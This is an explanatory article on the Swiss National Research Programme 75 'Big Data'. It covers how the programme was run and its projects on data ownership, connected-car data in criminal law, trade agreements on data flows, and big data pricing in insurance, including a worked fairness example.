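# The Swiss National Research Programme "Big Data" (NRP 75): its projects on society, law and regulation

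## The programme and its eight projects on society and law

National Research Programme 75 "Big Data" (NRP 75) funded research on how to store and analyse very large data sets, what to use them for, and how their use affects people and institutions. The Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF), Switzerland's main public funder of research, ran the programme from 2015 to 2022 with a budget of CHF 25 million. Most of the money went to computer science and to applications in fields such as medicine, transport and energy. Eight projects dealt with society, law and ethics. Six examined legal or ethical questions about data rights, trade rules, insurance, employment and research on people, and the other two studied how scientists and other professionals work with big data.

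The meaning of "big data" changes as technology does. In the programme's final report, the SNSF's *Big Data* of March 2023 (the Programme Résumé), the Steering Committee applies the term to data sets whose properties challenge current technology. Their size ranges from gigabytes to petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). Other relevant properties are the speed at which data arrive, the mix of formats and the uneven reliability of the contents. For the projects on law and ethics, size mattered less than what a company or a researcher can infer about someone by combining sources.

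### How the programme ran

In a National Research Programme (NRP), the government picks the subject and researchers compete for funding. Federal offices, research institutes and individuals can propose topics to the State Secretariat for Education, Research and Innovation. The Federal Council, which is the Swiss government, chooses among them and makes the SNSF fully responsible for carrying out the programme. The SNSF's *Call for proposals "Big Data"* (2015) reprints the legal criteria for a topic: Swiss research must be able to contribute significantly to solving the problem, the solution must need several disciplines, and usable results must be likely within five years.

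The Federal Council approved the big data programme on 24 June 2015, and the SNSF opened its call that September. Applicants had until 13 January 2016 to submit a pre-proposal of at most six pages. The Steering Committee, a panel of academics, then chose which applicants could submit a full research plan of up to 20 pages by 24 June 2016. The committee assessed these plans with the help of external reviews and recommended projects to the SNSF's National Research Council, which made the final decision. The main criteria were scientific quality and fit with the programme's goals, though the SNSF also promised priority to projects of high practical relevance. In early November 2016 the SNSF approved 36 of 172 proposals, according to its *Informatics, innovation and ethics*. It announced them publicly in February 2017 in *36 big data research projects*. Research ran from 2017 to 2021, the committee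 spent 2022 on the synthesis, and the Résumé came out in March 2023.

Sources give the number of projects as 36, 34 or 37. The SNSF's list of approved applications (*Bewilligte Gesuche*) of 1 November 2016 has 36: 13 on computing (Module 1), eight on society and regulation (Module 2) and 15 on applications (Module 3). The Résumé has 34. It omits Vasiliki Kantere's project in Geneva, on running big data applications across mixed computing infrastructures, and Guido Capitani's at the Paul Scherrer Institute, on structural biology. All eight Module 2 projects were completed.

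The SNSF also added three "cross-cutting activities" after the first selection. One examined the obstacles to sharing research data, another supported women in big data research, and the third was a task force on ethical, legal and social issues (the ELSI Task Force). The SNSF approved the task force in January 2018, according to *ELSI task force of the NRP "Big Data"* by the University of Zurich's Digital Society Initiative. Adding these three to the 34 projects gives the "37 research projects" in the SNSF's closing statement, *Big data, big challenges*.

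The SNSF had planned CHF 9 million for Module 1, 5 million for Module 2, 9 million for Module 3 and 2 million for knowledge transfer and administration. It expected a typical project to cost between 300,000 and 600,000 francs. The eight grants in Module 2 came to CHF 4,327,667 at approval, an average of about 541,000, and three of them exceeded 600,000. All 36 grants together came to about CHF 20.6 million, so Module 2 received 21 per cent of the research money. Without the two projects on how scientists and other professionals work with data, the share for law and ethics was about 15 per cent. The grant figures date from November 2016 and exclude later changes and the cross-cutting activities.

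The Steering Committee sifted the pre-proposals, recommended which full proposals to fund, and in 2023 put its name to the Résumé and its nine conclusions. Four of its six founding members held posts in computer science, including the president, Christian Jensen of Aalborg University. Reinhard Riedl works on digital technology management at the University of Applied Sciences in Bern. Rolf Weber, professor of business law in Zurich, was the only lawyer. Later members came from computer science, cancer research and mathematics. Nobody on the committee held a post in ethics, sociology or economics, although it had to judge proposals from those fields.

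External reviewers may have made up for some of that. The committee's membership matters more when reading the Résumé, because the committee alone is responsible for the text and, according to the imprint, its assessments need not match those of the research teams. Where a project's own publications and the Résumé differ, the publications are the better guide to what the project found.

### Personal data, consent and the two laws

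Data protection law restricts what others may do with personal data, which are data that relate to an identified or identifiable person. It does not cover other data, such as sensor readings from a wind turbine, which are normally not personal. The usual way to take personal data out of the law's scope is to anonymise them by removing or altering whatever ties a record to a person.

Re-identification links anonymised data back to the people it describes. Suppose a hospital deletes the names from a file of patients but keeps their birth dates, postcodes and diagnoses. Somebody with another file that contains names, birth dates and postcodes can match the two, and wherever only one person fits, they learn that person's diagnosis. Each further source makes a unique match more likely. Whether a file is anonymous therefore depends partly on which other files exist, which the hospital cannot know.

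The programme funded some technical ways to protect privacy. Michael Böhlen's project at the University of Zurich, in Module 1, developed tools for differential privacy, a technique that adds random noise to data so that individual records are hard to distinguish. The team tested its methods on data about the television habits of about 3 million people. Adding more noise improves privacy but makes the results less accurate, and Böhlen's tools let users set that balance themselves.

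Two further principles, informed consent and data minimisation, recur in nearly every project. Informed consent is permission from a person who has been told, and understands, what will happen to their data. Data minimisation means that an organisation collects and uses only the data it needs for a specific purpose. Big data makes both hard to apply, because analysts often assemble large data sets to find correlations that nobody expected, and it is hard to explain or limit in advance a use that nobody has thought of yet. Most people also cannot easily judge the contracts they accept or the risks of the analysis. The Steering Committee concluded in the SNSF's Résumé that the traditional principles are "ill-suited to big data" and urgently need rethinking.

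In Switzerland these principles come from two main laws. The Swiss Federal Act on Data Protection (FADP) covers companies and federal authorities, while the cantons have their own laws for cantonal bodies. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018 and also covers Swiss companies that offer goods or services to people in the EU.

The GDPR took effect in the second year of the projects' research. The revised FADP took effect on 1 September 2023, about two years after most of the research had ended and six months after the Résumé appeared. A finding from NRP 75 about a gap in Swiss law therefore describes either the law before the revision or a revised text that no court had yet applied.

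### What the SNSF asked for, and what it got

The SNSF's call set out six areas for Module 2. The longest passage covers regulation and begins with the problem of re-identification, including across borders. Data that are not personal when they leave Switzerland can become personal when someone links them with other sources in a country whose law does not protect the people concerned. The SNSF wanted to know what level of protection is desirable and how to guarantee it, given that data managers often lack the expertise to tell what the law permits.

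The same passage also covers personalisation, meaning prices or terms that depend on data about the individual customer. In its examples, insurers might offer low premiums only to customers who let them monitor their lifestyle, and employers might buy estimates, based on job application documents, of how likely a candidate is to have a child, fall ill or have family problems. The SNSF asked researchers to study such side effects and to analyse in advance how regulation would address them.

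The other areas were broader:

- **Acceptability:** why people accept some uses of big data and resist others.
- **Ecosystems:** how companies, users and public bodies depend on each other for data, including monopolies and open data for the public good.
- **Economic and social impact:** what big data does to innovation, markets and social life.
- **Education:** whether individuals understand how others collect, combine and sell data about them.
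- **Research method:** whether science still needs theory once data are plentiful.

The SNSF wanted "actionable outcomes, including specific policy recommendations" from this work. Its list of expected outputs included legislative activity, which was ambitious for grants of about half a million francs.

The table below gives the eight projects with the sums in the SNSF's list of approved applications.

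| Leader | University | Question | Grant (CHF) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabine Gless | Basel | Who has which rights in data, and when may data serve as evidence in criminal proceedings? | 624,856 |
| Mira Burri | Lucerne | What do trade agreements prescribe about data, and how does that affect national law? | 549,776 |
| Markus Christen | Zurich | What ethical and legal problems arise when private insurers use big data to personalise contracts? | 471,739 |
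| Antoinette Weibel | St. Gallen | How do personnel departments use big data, and how does this affect employees' trust? | 517,989 |
| Bernice Elger | Basel | Which ethical and legal rules suit research with health records and social media data? | 400,062 |
| Effy Vayena | Zurich (ETH Zurich in the Résumé) | Can existing ethics oversight cope with big data in health? | 611,988 |
| Sophie Mützel | Lucerne | Which methods and skills does sociology need for big data? | 654,223 |
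| Reto Knutti | ETH Zurich | How uncertain are climate predictions that use big data? | 497,034 |

The selected projects covered regulation well but not the economic side of the call. No project focused on monopolies in data markets or on the effect of big data on innovation and jobs across the economy. Module 3 included economic research, but Michael Lechner's team in St. Gallen, for instance, used large data sets to evaluate policies and did not study how big data affects the economy. One project studied personalised pricing in insurance, but none studied it for shops, loans or the dating agencies that the SNSF had also mentioned.

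The programme addressed public acceptance only indirectly. In the foundation's closing statement, Markus Christen cited a survey and media analysis which found that the public distrusts big data but also believes in its potential. Weibel's project covered trust, but only between employees and employers. No Module 2 project studied what ordinary citizens understand about the trade in their data, though the programme produced teaching material for secondary schools with the Museum of Communication in Bern.

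The most conspicuous gap is democracy, which no project took as its main subject, although the SNSF had named it in 2015 among the things big data might affect. In 2023 the Steering Committee called for more research on it, citing false information and data manipulation on social media. An open call can fund only what applicants propose, so the gap may be due as much to the 172 proposals as to the committee's choices. The SNSF had kept a second call in reserve in case of "significant thematic gaps", but the programme's published timeline lists only one call.

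### Two projects on knowledge and method

Sophie Mützel's project had the largest grant in Module 2. It started from the observation that sociologists train mainly on surveys and interviews, although big data record much of the social life they study. The team examined sociology alongside two newer fields, data science and data journalism. According to the University of Lucerne, doctoral students worked on the individual fields while Mützel handled the synthesis.

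The team analysed more than 750 sociology syllabi from German universities and found four distinct cultures of teaching methods. The SNSF's *Big data in practice* reports that big data rarely appeared in the syllabi, either as material to analyse or as a set of techniques. To study data science in Switzerland, the team read some 4,300 online job advertisements, 34 policy and strategy papers and 40 new university curricula. It found that data science has its own recognisable tools and practices and cuts across disciplines, and that computer science and statistics compete over it. Ethnographic work on data journalism showed that newsrooms have to fit the new practices to existing journalistic ones.

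Mützel's team recommended more data literacy, visual literacy and computational thinking in bachelor's degrees. It also argued that data scientists need sociology, because most of their curricula follow technical traditions while much of their data comes from social behaviour. The document counts are good evidence of what universities and employers write down, but weaker evidence of what students can do. The German syllabi are not direct evidence of sociology teaching in Switzerland.

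Reto Knutti's project came closest to addressing a claim the SNSF had cited in its call, that a "data deluge" makes the scientific method obsolete. Climate research is a good place to test this claim because it already has strong theory. Conventional models calculate temperature and rainfall from the physics of air, heat and water, whereas machine learning can find patterns in measurements without using physical equations. Knutti's team combined the two approaches. Its climate scientists built the models, and its philosophers analysed the arguments that lead from data to prediction.

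The team's practical work included predicting urban heat islands, the parts of a city that stay warmer than their surroundings, at high resolution and studying how vegetation and other factors affect city temperatures. The team also developed tools for using cheap sensors, which produce many readings of uneven quality. The researchers separated uncertainty due to the prediction algorithm from uncertainty due to its limited training data. This distinction is useful because more measurements can reduce the uncertainty from limited data but cannot fix an unsuitable algorithm. *Understanding and assessing uncertainty of observational climate datasets for model evaluation* (Zumwald, Knüsel and colleagues, 2020) reviews ways to assess uncertainty in the measurements themselves using ensembles, which are sets of alternative versions of the same data.

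According to the project, how much a prediction needs theory depends on whether anyone can check it. Forecasters can compare each day's weather forecast with the actual weather, so a purely statistical method can earn trust through its record. Nobody can do this for climate predictions several decades ahead, so confidence in them has to come largely from understanding the processes that produce the result. The SNSF's *Uncertainty in big data applications* describes machine learning as "inherently limited in this respect", though powerful at extracting patterns. This is a good argument against the "end of theory" in climate science, but it is weaker in a business such as insurance, where a company can compare its predictions with actual claims every year.

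## Who controls data: ownership, access and trade rules

Sabine Gless and Herbert Zech, law professors in Basel, led the largest of the six projects on law and ethics, which focused on cars. In November 2016, Gless introduced *Intelligenter Verkehr*, a special issue of the Swiss online law journal Jusletter IT, by describing what could be done with pooled data on everyone's daily routes. The data could be used to prevent traffic jams, to send a self-driving car on a detour past the shops because its passenger might need a haircut, or to help the police identify everyone who was near a crime.

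Her editorial also mentions the ordinary car accident, which raises all the project's questions. Suppose a partly self-driving car is steering itself along a motorway, alerts the driver to take over, and seconds later hits another vehicle and injures a man in it. The car has recorded its speed, position and braking, and when it alerted the driver. Who may sell or see that record? May a court use it to convict the driver? Who is the victim if somebody steals it?

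### Four theses on one car

The University of Basel's *Legal Challenges in Big Data* was to include four doctoral theses, on property rights, consumer protection, criminal investigations, and the "guardians" of data in criminal justice. Zech grouped the first two under "allocating benefits" and the others under "averting risks". The university added an informatics package to supply traffic data.

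Two of the theses became open-access books. *Datenschutz als Vermögensrecht* (Schmidt 2020) examines how data protection law is developing into a law of data trading. *Gehackte Fahrzeuge* ("Hacked Vehicles", Möhrke-Sobolewski 2021) analyses who may initiate a prosecution after an attack on a car's location data. Dario Stagno, another of the doctoral researchers, wrote with Gless on digital assistants as a source of evidence.

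The project also brought together speakers with opposing views at the University of Basel's *Law & Robots Workshop 2017*. A Zurich prosecutor argued for using big data to prosecute efficiently, while Hanspeter Thür, a former federal data protection commissioner, called for efficient limits on it. A lawyer from the mobility company moovel discussed the rights that investment might justify, and the Zurich lawyer Martin Steiger argued for leaving data free for everyone to use.

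### Why nobody owns the record

Data ownership, in this debate, means an exclusive property right in data, enforceable against everyone. There are serious arguments for such a right, and Zech himself had helped to make them. In a 2015 article in the German journal *Computer und Recht*, he considered a right for the "data producer", meaning whoever runs the recording device at their own economic risk. For a car, that would usually be its keeper, and the manufacturer would have to buy the data from them.

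The main argument for data ownership, for which Schmidt cites Zech, is that the law creates markets in intangible goods by assigning transferable rights to them. Without such a right, the keeper of the car has little to sell, because the manufacturer already has the record on its servers. The European Commission suggested a data producer's right in January 2017.

Peter Neuenschwander and Simon Oeschger pointed out in Jusletter IT that Swiss bankruptcy law gave customers no right to reclaim data stored with a bankrupt provider. The law did let owners reclaim physical objects they had left with one.

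Against this, the SNSF sets out the following reasoning in the Résumé:

1. Property law generally covers physical objects. The memory chip in the car is one, but the record on it is not.
2. Anyone with access can copy data. The same record can sit in the car, on the manufacturer's servers and in an insurer's file.
3. Many people can use data at once without getting in each other's way. Two people cannot drive the same car to different places, but ten can study the same crash.
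4. Copyright requires an individual intellectual creation, and a log of braking pressure contains none.
5. Related rights, tort law and personality rights can help in particular situations, but none of them supplies a general framework.

This shows that Swiss law does not currently recognise data ownership, but it is a less convincing reason never to introduce it. Inventions are also intangible and easy to copy, yet legislators created patents for them. However, patents reward people for making something that might otherwise not exist, whereas a modern car produces data whether or not anybody owns the data.

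In Jusletter IT, Florent Thouvenin and Rolf Weber argued that existing rules already confer positions similar to property, that nobody had offered a convincing theoretical justification for full data ownership, and that its absence caused no insurmountable practical problems. Ownership would instead create new problems of design and enforcement. In the accident, for example, the keeper paid for the car, the driver made the journey, the manufacturer built the sensors, and the injured man may appear in the camera footage. A legislator would have to give the right to one of them or divide it among all four.

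The Gless and Zech project also opposed data ownership. According to NRP 75's *Legal challenges of big data*, the project concluded that a property law in data, personal or not, would probably do more harm than good because it could hinder competition and innovation. The legal scholars interviewed in Bernice Elger's project rejected ownership too. The Résumé adds less independent support than it seems to, since Weber sat on the Steering Committee.

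Later legislation gives Thouvenin and Weber better support, because Parliament closed the insolvency gap without making anyone the owner of data. Since August 2021, Article 242b of the Swiss Debt Enforcement and Bankruptcy Act has allowed anyone with a statutory or contractual right to data to demand that a bankrupt estate give them access to it or hand it over.

### Holders, trustees and access

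Instead of ownership, the project proposed rights to data access and data transfer, and a distinction between "data holders" and "data trustees". A holder controls the data, as the manufacturer does here. A trustee looks after data in the interest of others and would therefore owe them duties that a holder does not. The project kept individual consent as the crucial instrument for fair trade in data.

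In practice, control over vehicle data depends on who holds the data. *Grand theft API* (Ebbers, Gense and colleagues, 2024) describes how modern vehicles continuously send mileage, tyre pressure, expected range and location to the manufacturer's cloud, where owners can view them through an app. Jan Spittka and Marcus Schreibauer had already stressed the difference between "offline" and "online" vehicles in the 2016 issue of Jusletter IT. Whoever has the car has any data stored in it, but once the car is online, the manufacturer has the data too, usually in a more convenient form.

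So the manufacturer is best placed to sell the record, although data protection law limits what it may do. Schmidt considers data protection rights less than property, because a court can weigh them against other interests and a person cannot transfer them to a buyer. Companies still trade in personal data, largely by relying on consent. According to the SNSF, one of the project's analyses found that a person who agrees to share data with a provider gives up only part of their right to privacy. A driver who clicked "accept" in the car's app has therefore not approved every later sale of the data.

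The injured man has a harder time because he has no contract with the manufacturer and much of the record concerns someone else. Alfred Früh argued in Jusletter IT that factual control of data can harm individuals, businesses or society as a whole, and outlined new access rights as a remedy. Most of the access rules that the SNSF found in Swiss law were in antitrust law. They require the applicant to define a market and prove market power, in proceedings so slow that the situation has often changed before the authority decides. These rules are useless to the injured man, though they might suit a chain of independent garages.

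### The access model in current law

Two laws now make it possible to test the access model. Article 28 of the revised FADP gives people a right to data portability, which lets them obtain their personal data in a common electronic format or have it sent to another provider if this does not require disproportionate effort. The right covers data that is processed automatically, either with the person's consent or in direct connection with a contract. The Data Protection Ordinance extends it to data that a company collects by observing how someone uses a device, so a driver can ask for data on her speed and position.

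The ordinance excludes data the company derives from its own evaluation. If the car has calculated from the driver's steering that she was drowsy, she cannot take that score with her, but she can ask to see it under the FADP's separate right to information.

The European Union's Data Act (Regulation 2023/2854), which has applied since 12 September 2025, goes further. It covers both personal and non-personal data from connected products such as cars and washing machines. If the "user", who owns, rents or leases the product, asks for the data, the data holder must provide what it can readily obtain, free of charge and, where feasible, in real time. The user can also have the data sent to a third party, such as an independent garage. Manufacturers must build easy access into products that reach the market after 12 September 2026. Like the Swiss ordinance, the act excludes data that a company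 has inferred or derived.

On the sale of the record, the Data Act comes close to Zech's earlier proposal. A holder may use non-personal data from the product only under a contract with the user, and may pass them to others only to fulfil that contract. This gives the user a veto much like a property right, though it is not called one. The act also rules out the special EU database right for data from connected products, which was one way manufacturers might have claimed exclusivity.

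Legislators have chosen access over ownership, as the project recommended. The laws favour people who have a relationship with the product. Neither law gives the injured man a general right to the other car's record, so he still depends on civil procedure or on the prosecutor. The Data Act does not directly help a driver in Switzerland either, because it protects users in the EU, although it also binds Swiss companies that put connected products on the EU market. Manufacturers can invoke trade secrets to withhold data in some circumstances, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed strengthening that protection.

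### The car as a witness

Prosecutors can obtain evidence by compulsion, so they do not need data portability. Crash data may be stored in a car's airbag control module, and the forensic specialist Jörg Arnold described in Jusletter IT how investigators retrieve them and which legal questions remain open. The manufacturer also has a stake in the outcome, because the product may be defective if the data show that the car requested help too late.

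Using the record against the driver may conflict with her privilege against self-incrimination, which allows suspects to stay silent and refuse to help convict themselves. In *Saunders v. United Kingdom* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights held that the privilege does not cover material that exists independently of the suspect's will, such as documents seized under a warrant or blood samples. On that reading, the criminal court can use the record, because it existed before anyone suspected the driver and the prosecutor can obtain it from the manufacturer without her having to speak.

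The counter-argument is that she produced the record herself and could not have driven without producing it. A connected car records its driver on every journey, whereas a blood sample reveals one fact at one moment. The SNSF reports the project's view that car data may violate the privilege, not that they always do. One of the planned theses examined the narrower question of excluding data that robots generate in a defendant's private sphere. That exclusion seems easier to defend, at least for a voice assistant in a living room, because a living room is more private than a motorway.

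Meyer and Zurkinden (2025) discuss motorway pilots at automation level 3, where the car drives itself under certain conditions and a human must take over on request. Swiss law does not allow drivers to use these systems in the way some advertisements promise, and probably few drivers know this. A detailed record of the drive could lead to a driver's conviction for using the system as advertised.

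The record may also be wrong. A speed reading is a measurement that an expert can check against skid marks or damage. A statement that the driver was drowsy is an evaluation of her behaviour by a machine, which the defence cannot cross-examine. Much of Gless's later work, listed in Gless (2026), deals with this problem, starting with "AI in the Courtroom" (2020), a comparative study of machine evidence in criminal trials. In 2022 she, Xuan Di and Emily Silverman proposed that crowdsourced data could help to challenge evidence from in-car technology. In 2024 Silverman, Arnold and Gless set out a taxonomy and a standardised approach for evaluative data.

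Crowdsourcing could help the defence because data from a thousand drivers might show that a drowsiness detector often raises false alarms, which one driver cannot show alone. This requires drivers to be able to get the detector's evaluations out of their cars. Neither the portability right nor the Data Act covers derived data such as these evaluations, although this is the data for which the defence would most need those rights.

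### Who is the victim of a stolen record?

Article 143bis of the Swiss Criminal Code makes it an offence to hack into someone else's computer system, but the authorities prosecute only if the injured person files a complaint. Möhrke-Sobolewski asks who that person is when a stranger tracks a car's location in real time. It might be the vehicle's owner, or only the person entitled to decide about the data. When the car is leased and its data is stored on a manufacturer's server, these are different people, and the driver being tracked may be neither.

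The interests of the driver and the manufacturer can also conflict. The driver wants the stalker punished, while the manufacturer may prefer to keep its security flaw quiet. If only the manufacturer counts as the injured party and it does not file a complaint, there can be no prosecution. The law could extend the right of complaint to others. It could also let prosecutors act on their own initiative, although some victims would rather avoid a public trial about where they have been. The project wanted criminal law to look more for what NRP 75 calls the "data privileged" than for a classic victim of crime. This approach is sensible, but it does not yet give prosecutors a test they could apply.

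A case at Volkswagen has since shown the scale of the problem. A source passed inadequately protected company data to the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, which then presented the data. The data covered 807,357 vehicles and included locations accurate to about ten centimetres for 468,721 of them. A separate set of more than 600,000 user entries contained names and email addresses. Volkswagen denied that sensitive information was involved.

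The Swiss hacking offence leaves a further gap in such cases because it protects only systems that have special safeguards against access. If a company's system has no such safeguards, an intruder may not have committed this offence, and the question of who may complain about it does not arise.

### When the record crosses a border

Car manufacturers store data in other countries, but national privacy laws restrict sending data abroad. Mira Burri's project in Lucerne studied how trade agreements restrict those laws. NRP 75's *Trade agreements* describes regulating big data across borders as a dilemma, because it challenges the sovereignty of states but can also create a significant barrier to free trade.

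Burri's team analysed hundreds of agreements from two decades and published the results in an open database called TAPED (Trade Agreements Provisions on Electronic Commerce and Data). For each agreement, the coders record which subjects it covers and how binding each commitment is. A promise to "endeavour" counts as soft, an enforceable obligation counts as hard, and some provisions mix the two. The SNSF lists the OECD, the UK's trade department and the World Economic Forum among the database's users. The agreements the project needed were available, while several other projects in the programme struggled to obtain data.

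The team found a growing number of provisions on subjects such as electronic commerce, data protection and open government data. Commitments on data flows have also become more binding. In their 2007 agreement, South Korea and the United States promised only to try to avoid unnecessary barriers to electronic information flows. By contrast, the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), which eleven Pacific countries signed in 2018 and the United Kingdom joined in 2024, requires each party to allow businesses to transfer information, including personal information, across borders (Article 14.11).

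If a CPTPP country ordered manufacturers to keep drivers' location records within its territory to protect privacy, the order would restrict transfers and so conflict with the basic rule. The country could still defend it under an exception for legitimate public policy objectives, and privacy would very likely qualify. It would then have to show that the order is neither arbitrary discrimination nor a disguised restriction on trade, and that it goes no further than the objective requires.

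A privacy law can fail on the last condition. Another party could argue that encryption or a strict contract with the foreign data centre would protect drivers just as well. If an arbitration panel agrees, the country has to change its law or face trade retaliation, even if a large parliamentary majority supported the law. People who mainly work on trade therefore decide how much room the clause leaves for privacy laws.

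A treaty can also leave governments more freedom to protect privacy. The EU's 2020 agreement with the United Kingdom bans certain requirements to store data locally but lets each side keep its own rules on personal data transfers, as long as its law offers general instruments that make transfers possible. Coding the treaties shows how such models spread from one to another, but Burri's project also had to examine domestic law to find out whether a treaty had caused a government to drop a privacy law.

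In Conclusion 9, the Steering Committee calls for more harmonisation of regulations across borders. The SNSF recommends further support for Switzerland's part in trade negotiations, Swiss input to the OECD's guidelines on responsible business conduct, and efforts against fragmented rules for the data economy. It sees an opening for Switzerland because so many international organisations have their headquarters there. The committee does not choose between the Pacific and the European approach to privacy. That choice is the hard part, because everyone can favour harmonisation while hoping that others will change their rules.

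The talks on electronic commerce at the World Trade Organization (WTO), which were still going on when the committee wrote, bear this out. In July 2024 the negotiating countries published a stabilised text with rules on matters such as electronic signatures and online consumer protection, but without a general obligation to let data flow across borders. The United States had withdrawn its support for such an obligation in October 2023. Even this more limited text can become part of the WTO's rules only by consensus of all members, including those that never took part in the talks. Governments that want binding rules on data flows still have to rely on bilateral and regional agreements, which also cause the fragmentation.

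### Why researchers do not share data

Gless also led "Open Data and Legal Strings", the cross-cutting study of why publicly funded research data so often stay closed. Her team interviewed researchers from NRP 75 and from NRP 77, a sister programme on digital transformation, and research administrators, then analysed the legal issues behind their complaints. The team aimed to produce a decision tree that researchers could use to check for legal problems before sharing data.

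The SNSF lists some mundane obstacles, such as paying for data preparation, maintaining data quality and choosing a repository. Researchers also confuse open data, which anyone may reuse, with FAIR data, which must be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable but may come with restrictions. Interviews like these can identify obstacles but don't reliably show how often each one prevents a data set from being published.

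The legal obstacles include copyright, licences, anonymisation, the lack of rules on "data ownership" and whether people's original consent covers a second use of their data. Even if legal scholars have rejected the concept of data ownership, a researcher with a finished data set still has to find out who is allowed to release it.

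## Decisions about customers and employees: insurance and human resources

Insurers, like prosecutors, are interested in the data that a connected car records. An insurer that knows when and how somebody drives can charge her for her own risk instead of the average risk of drivers her age. Markus Christen's project in Zurich, "Between Solidarity and Personalisation", was about how far private insurers should personalise prices in this way. Solidarity here means that people with low risks support people with high risks, as in Swiss mandatory health insurance. In most private insurance, customers are supposed to cover their own expected costs.

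*Big Data Ethics Recommendations for the Insurance Industry* (Christen, George and colleagues, 2019) lists 14 team members, six from the University of Zurich, five from the University of Applied Sciences of the Grisons and three from Swiss Re, a Zurich company that insures other insurers. The team discussed drafts of its recommendations with industry experts in three workshops. This collaboration gave the researchers inside knowledge, but it also means that the industry helped write the advice addressed to it.

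### Newspapers, customers and experts

The team analysed 251 articles from Swiss newspapers and 258 from American ones, published between 2011 and 2018, and found five dominant frames, or ways of presenting big data. Four were favourable, focusing for example on advances in research or better products. The fifth, about the abuse of data, was somewhat stronger in Switzerland. Christen and colleagues conclude that the public debate leans towards opportunities. This doesn't follow from the number of frames alone, because the four favourable frames could fill fewer articles than the critical one.

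The customer survey, which covered 1,081 people in Switzerland and 1,083 in the United States, is more useful. Respondents resisted the use of data that seemed unrelated to what the policy insures. Resistance was stronger among people for whom privacy, fairness or solidarity is a "protected value", one they refuse to trade for other benefits. Driving data has an obvious connection to the risk covered by car insurance, while an analysis of someone's online posts to find out how much she would pay for extra cover does not. These are stated attitudes, though, and some respondents might accept the analysis for a discount.

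A separate survey of industry experts drew only 23 responses, so it offers at most weak evidence that companies have people who know about ethics but lack guidelines.

### Why data protection law ended up in charge

In *Big Data in the Insurance Industry*, Thouvenin, Suter and colleagues (2019) compared Swiss and Californian law on health, car and renters insurance. Both systems leave almost no room for individual prices in mandatory health insurance, but they differ on car and renters insurance. California requires insurers to get the Insurance Commissioner's prior approval for their rates, limits the data they may use, and forbids pricing by protected characteristics. Swiss insurers mostly have freedom of contract, and anti-discrimination law hardly restricts them, at least as long as their offers reflect a state-of-the-art risk assessment.

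The main obstacle in Switzerland is therefore data protection law. Thouvenin and colleagues found it unclear whether an insurer's own legitimate interests justify processing personal data to calculate individual prices, so they advised insurers always to obtain consent. They also consider data protection law the wrong body of law for regulating such prices. Its purpose is to give people privacy and some control over their data, and it does not address whether safe drivers should subsidise risky ones.

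Consent is especially unsuited to protecting solidarity. A safe driver has good reason to consent, because sharing her data will get her a discount, but the discount leaves less money to support other policyholders.

Two of the project's six recommendations therefore concern the state. The regulator should monitor what insurers do and, where necessary, add provisions to insurance law that prohibit personalisation or set conditions for it. Lawmakers should not settle the question indirectly through general principles of data protection and anti-discrimination law.

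The other four recommendations are for insurers. Insurers should avoid data unrelated to the insured risk, and show customers how they protect privacy, fairness and solidarity. They should also learn how machine learning can discriminate in prediction, pricing and fraud detection, and adapt their business ethics rules so that somebody is accountable for digital products. The Digital Society Initiative's *Big Data Ethics Recommendations for the Insurance Industry*, which presents the same six points with reasons, suggests handling conflicts between values by looking for sustainable solutions that burden the most disadvantaged people least.

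Insurers would probably lose the most from the advice on unrelated data, since much of what big data offers them is unexpected correlations. The first recommendation suits them better. If lawmakers loosened data protection before writing new insurance rules, insurers would face hardly any limits.

### Two hundred drivers

Indirect discrimination occurs when a rule disadvantages a protected group without mentioning it. *Choosing how to discriminate* (Loi and Christen, 2021) gives a British example. After a European court ruled in 2011 that insurers may not use sex to set premiums, British car insurers continued to ask about the type of car and any modifications to it, and men still paid more on average. Discrimination is direct only if the insurer deliberately uses membership of the group.

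Loi and Christen argue that an insurer often cannot remove indirect discrimination without making its predictions less accurate. In an invented example of this problem, 20 of the 100 drivers in group A and 60 of the 100 in group B drive at night. A night driver costs the insurer CHF 1,000 a year and a daytime driver CHF 500. Each of the three tariffs below brings in CHF 140,000 a year, exactly what the 200 drivers cost.

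| Tariff (CHF) | A, day | A, night | B, day | B, night | Average A | Average B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price by risk | 500 | 1,000 | 500 | 1,000 | 600 | 800 |
| One price for all | 700 | 700 | 700 | 700 | 700 | 700 |
| Price by risk and group | 600 | 1,100 | 400 | 900 | 700 | 700 |

Actuarial fairness, the industry's usual standard, requires equal prices for equal risks, which supports pricing by risk. Statistical parity requires equal results for the two groups, and pricing by risk fails this test because group B pays CHF 200 more on average. The single price satisfies both statistical parity and solidarity, but each daytime driver then pays CHF 200 more than their cost, and each night driver pays CHF 300 less than theirs.

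The third tariff gives both groups the same average premium and still charges CHF 500 more for driving at night. But it charges a daytime driver 600 in group A and 400 in group B, although both cost the insurer 500. It therefore removes indirect discrimination by introducing direct discrimination. It also violates what computer scientists call "fairness through unawareness", which means ignoring group membership. An insurer that wants parity must therefore either give up accuracy or deliberately treat the groups differently.

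An insurer that ignores the groups also cannot discover that group B pays more, because it doesn't know who belongs to B. The programme's task force on ethical, legal and social issues argued in its article on discrimination, as summarised by the SNSF, that a ban on processing group information cannot prevent discrimination, because auditors need that information to check an algorithm. The task force also wanted policy to allow different statistical standards for different cases.

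Whether group B has a legitimate complaint depends on why its members drive at night. Loi and Christen list four principles that count against a price difference, though other reasons may outweigh them:

- **Choice:** people should not pay more for something they did not choose.
- **Other people's choices:** a careful night driver should not pay for the reckless ones who share his hours.
- **Worthy choices:** a nurse on night shifts should not pay for doing useful work.
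- **Unjust statistics:** if members of group A kept group B out of daytime jobs, they cannot cite the resulting accident figures to justify their own lower prices.

The main argument for accuracy is adverse selection, in which low-risk customers leave and the average cost of insuring those who remain rises. If 60 of the 120 daytime drivers leave the insurer with the single price, it must raise that price from 700 to about 786, which gives the other 60 more reason to leave. Loi and Christen do not treat this as inevitable, because customers may not know their own risk and a legal ban on certain data stops every competitor from using it. Car liability insurance is also compulsory in Switzerland. If the law forbade all insurers to price by time of day, daytime drivers could not switch to an insurer that priced by their hours or go without cover, so the single price might well last.

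The other argument concerns incentives. A surcharge may lead someone to drive home earlier, but it can do little to change when the nurse drives, because she doesn't set her own shifts.

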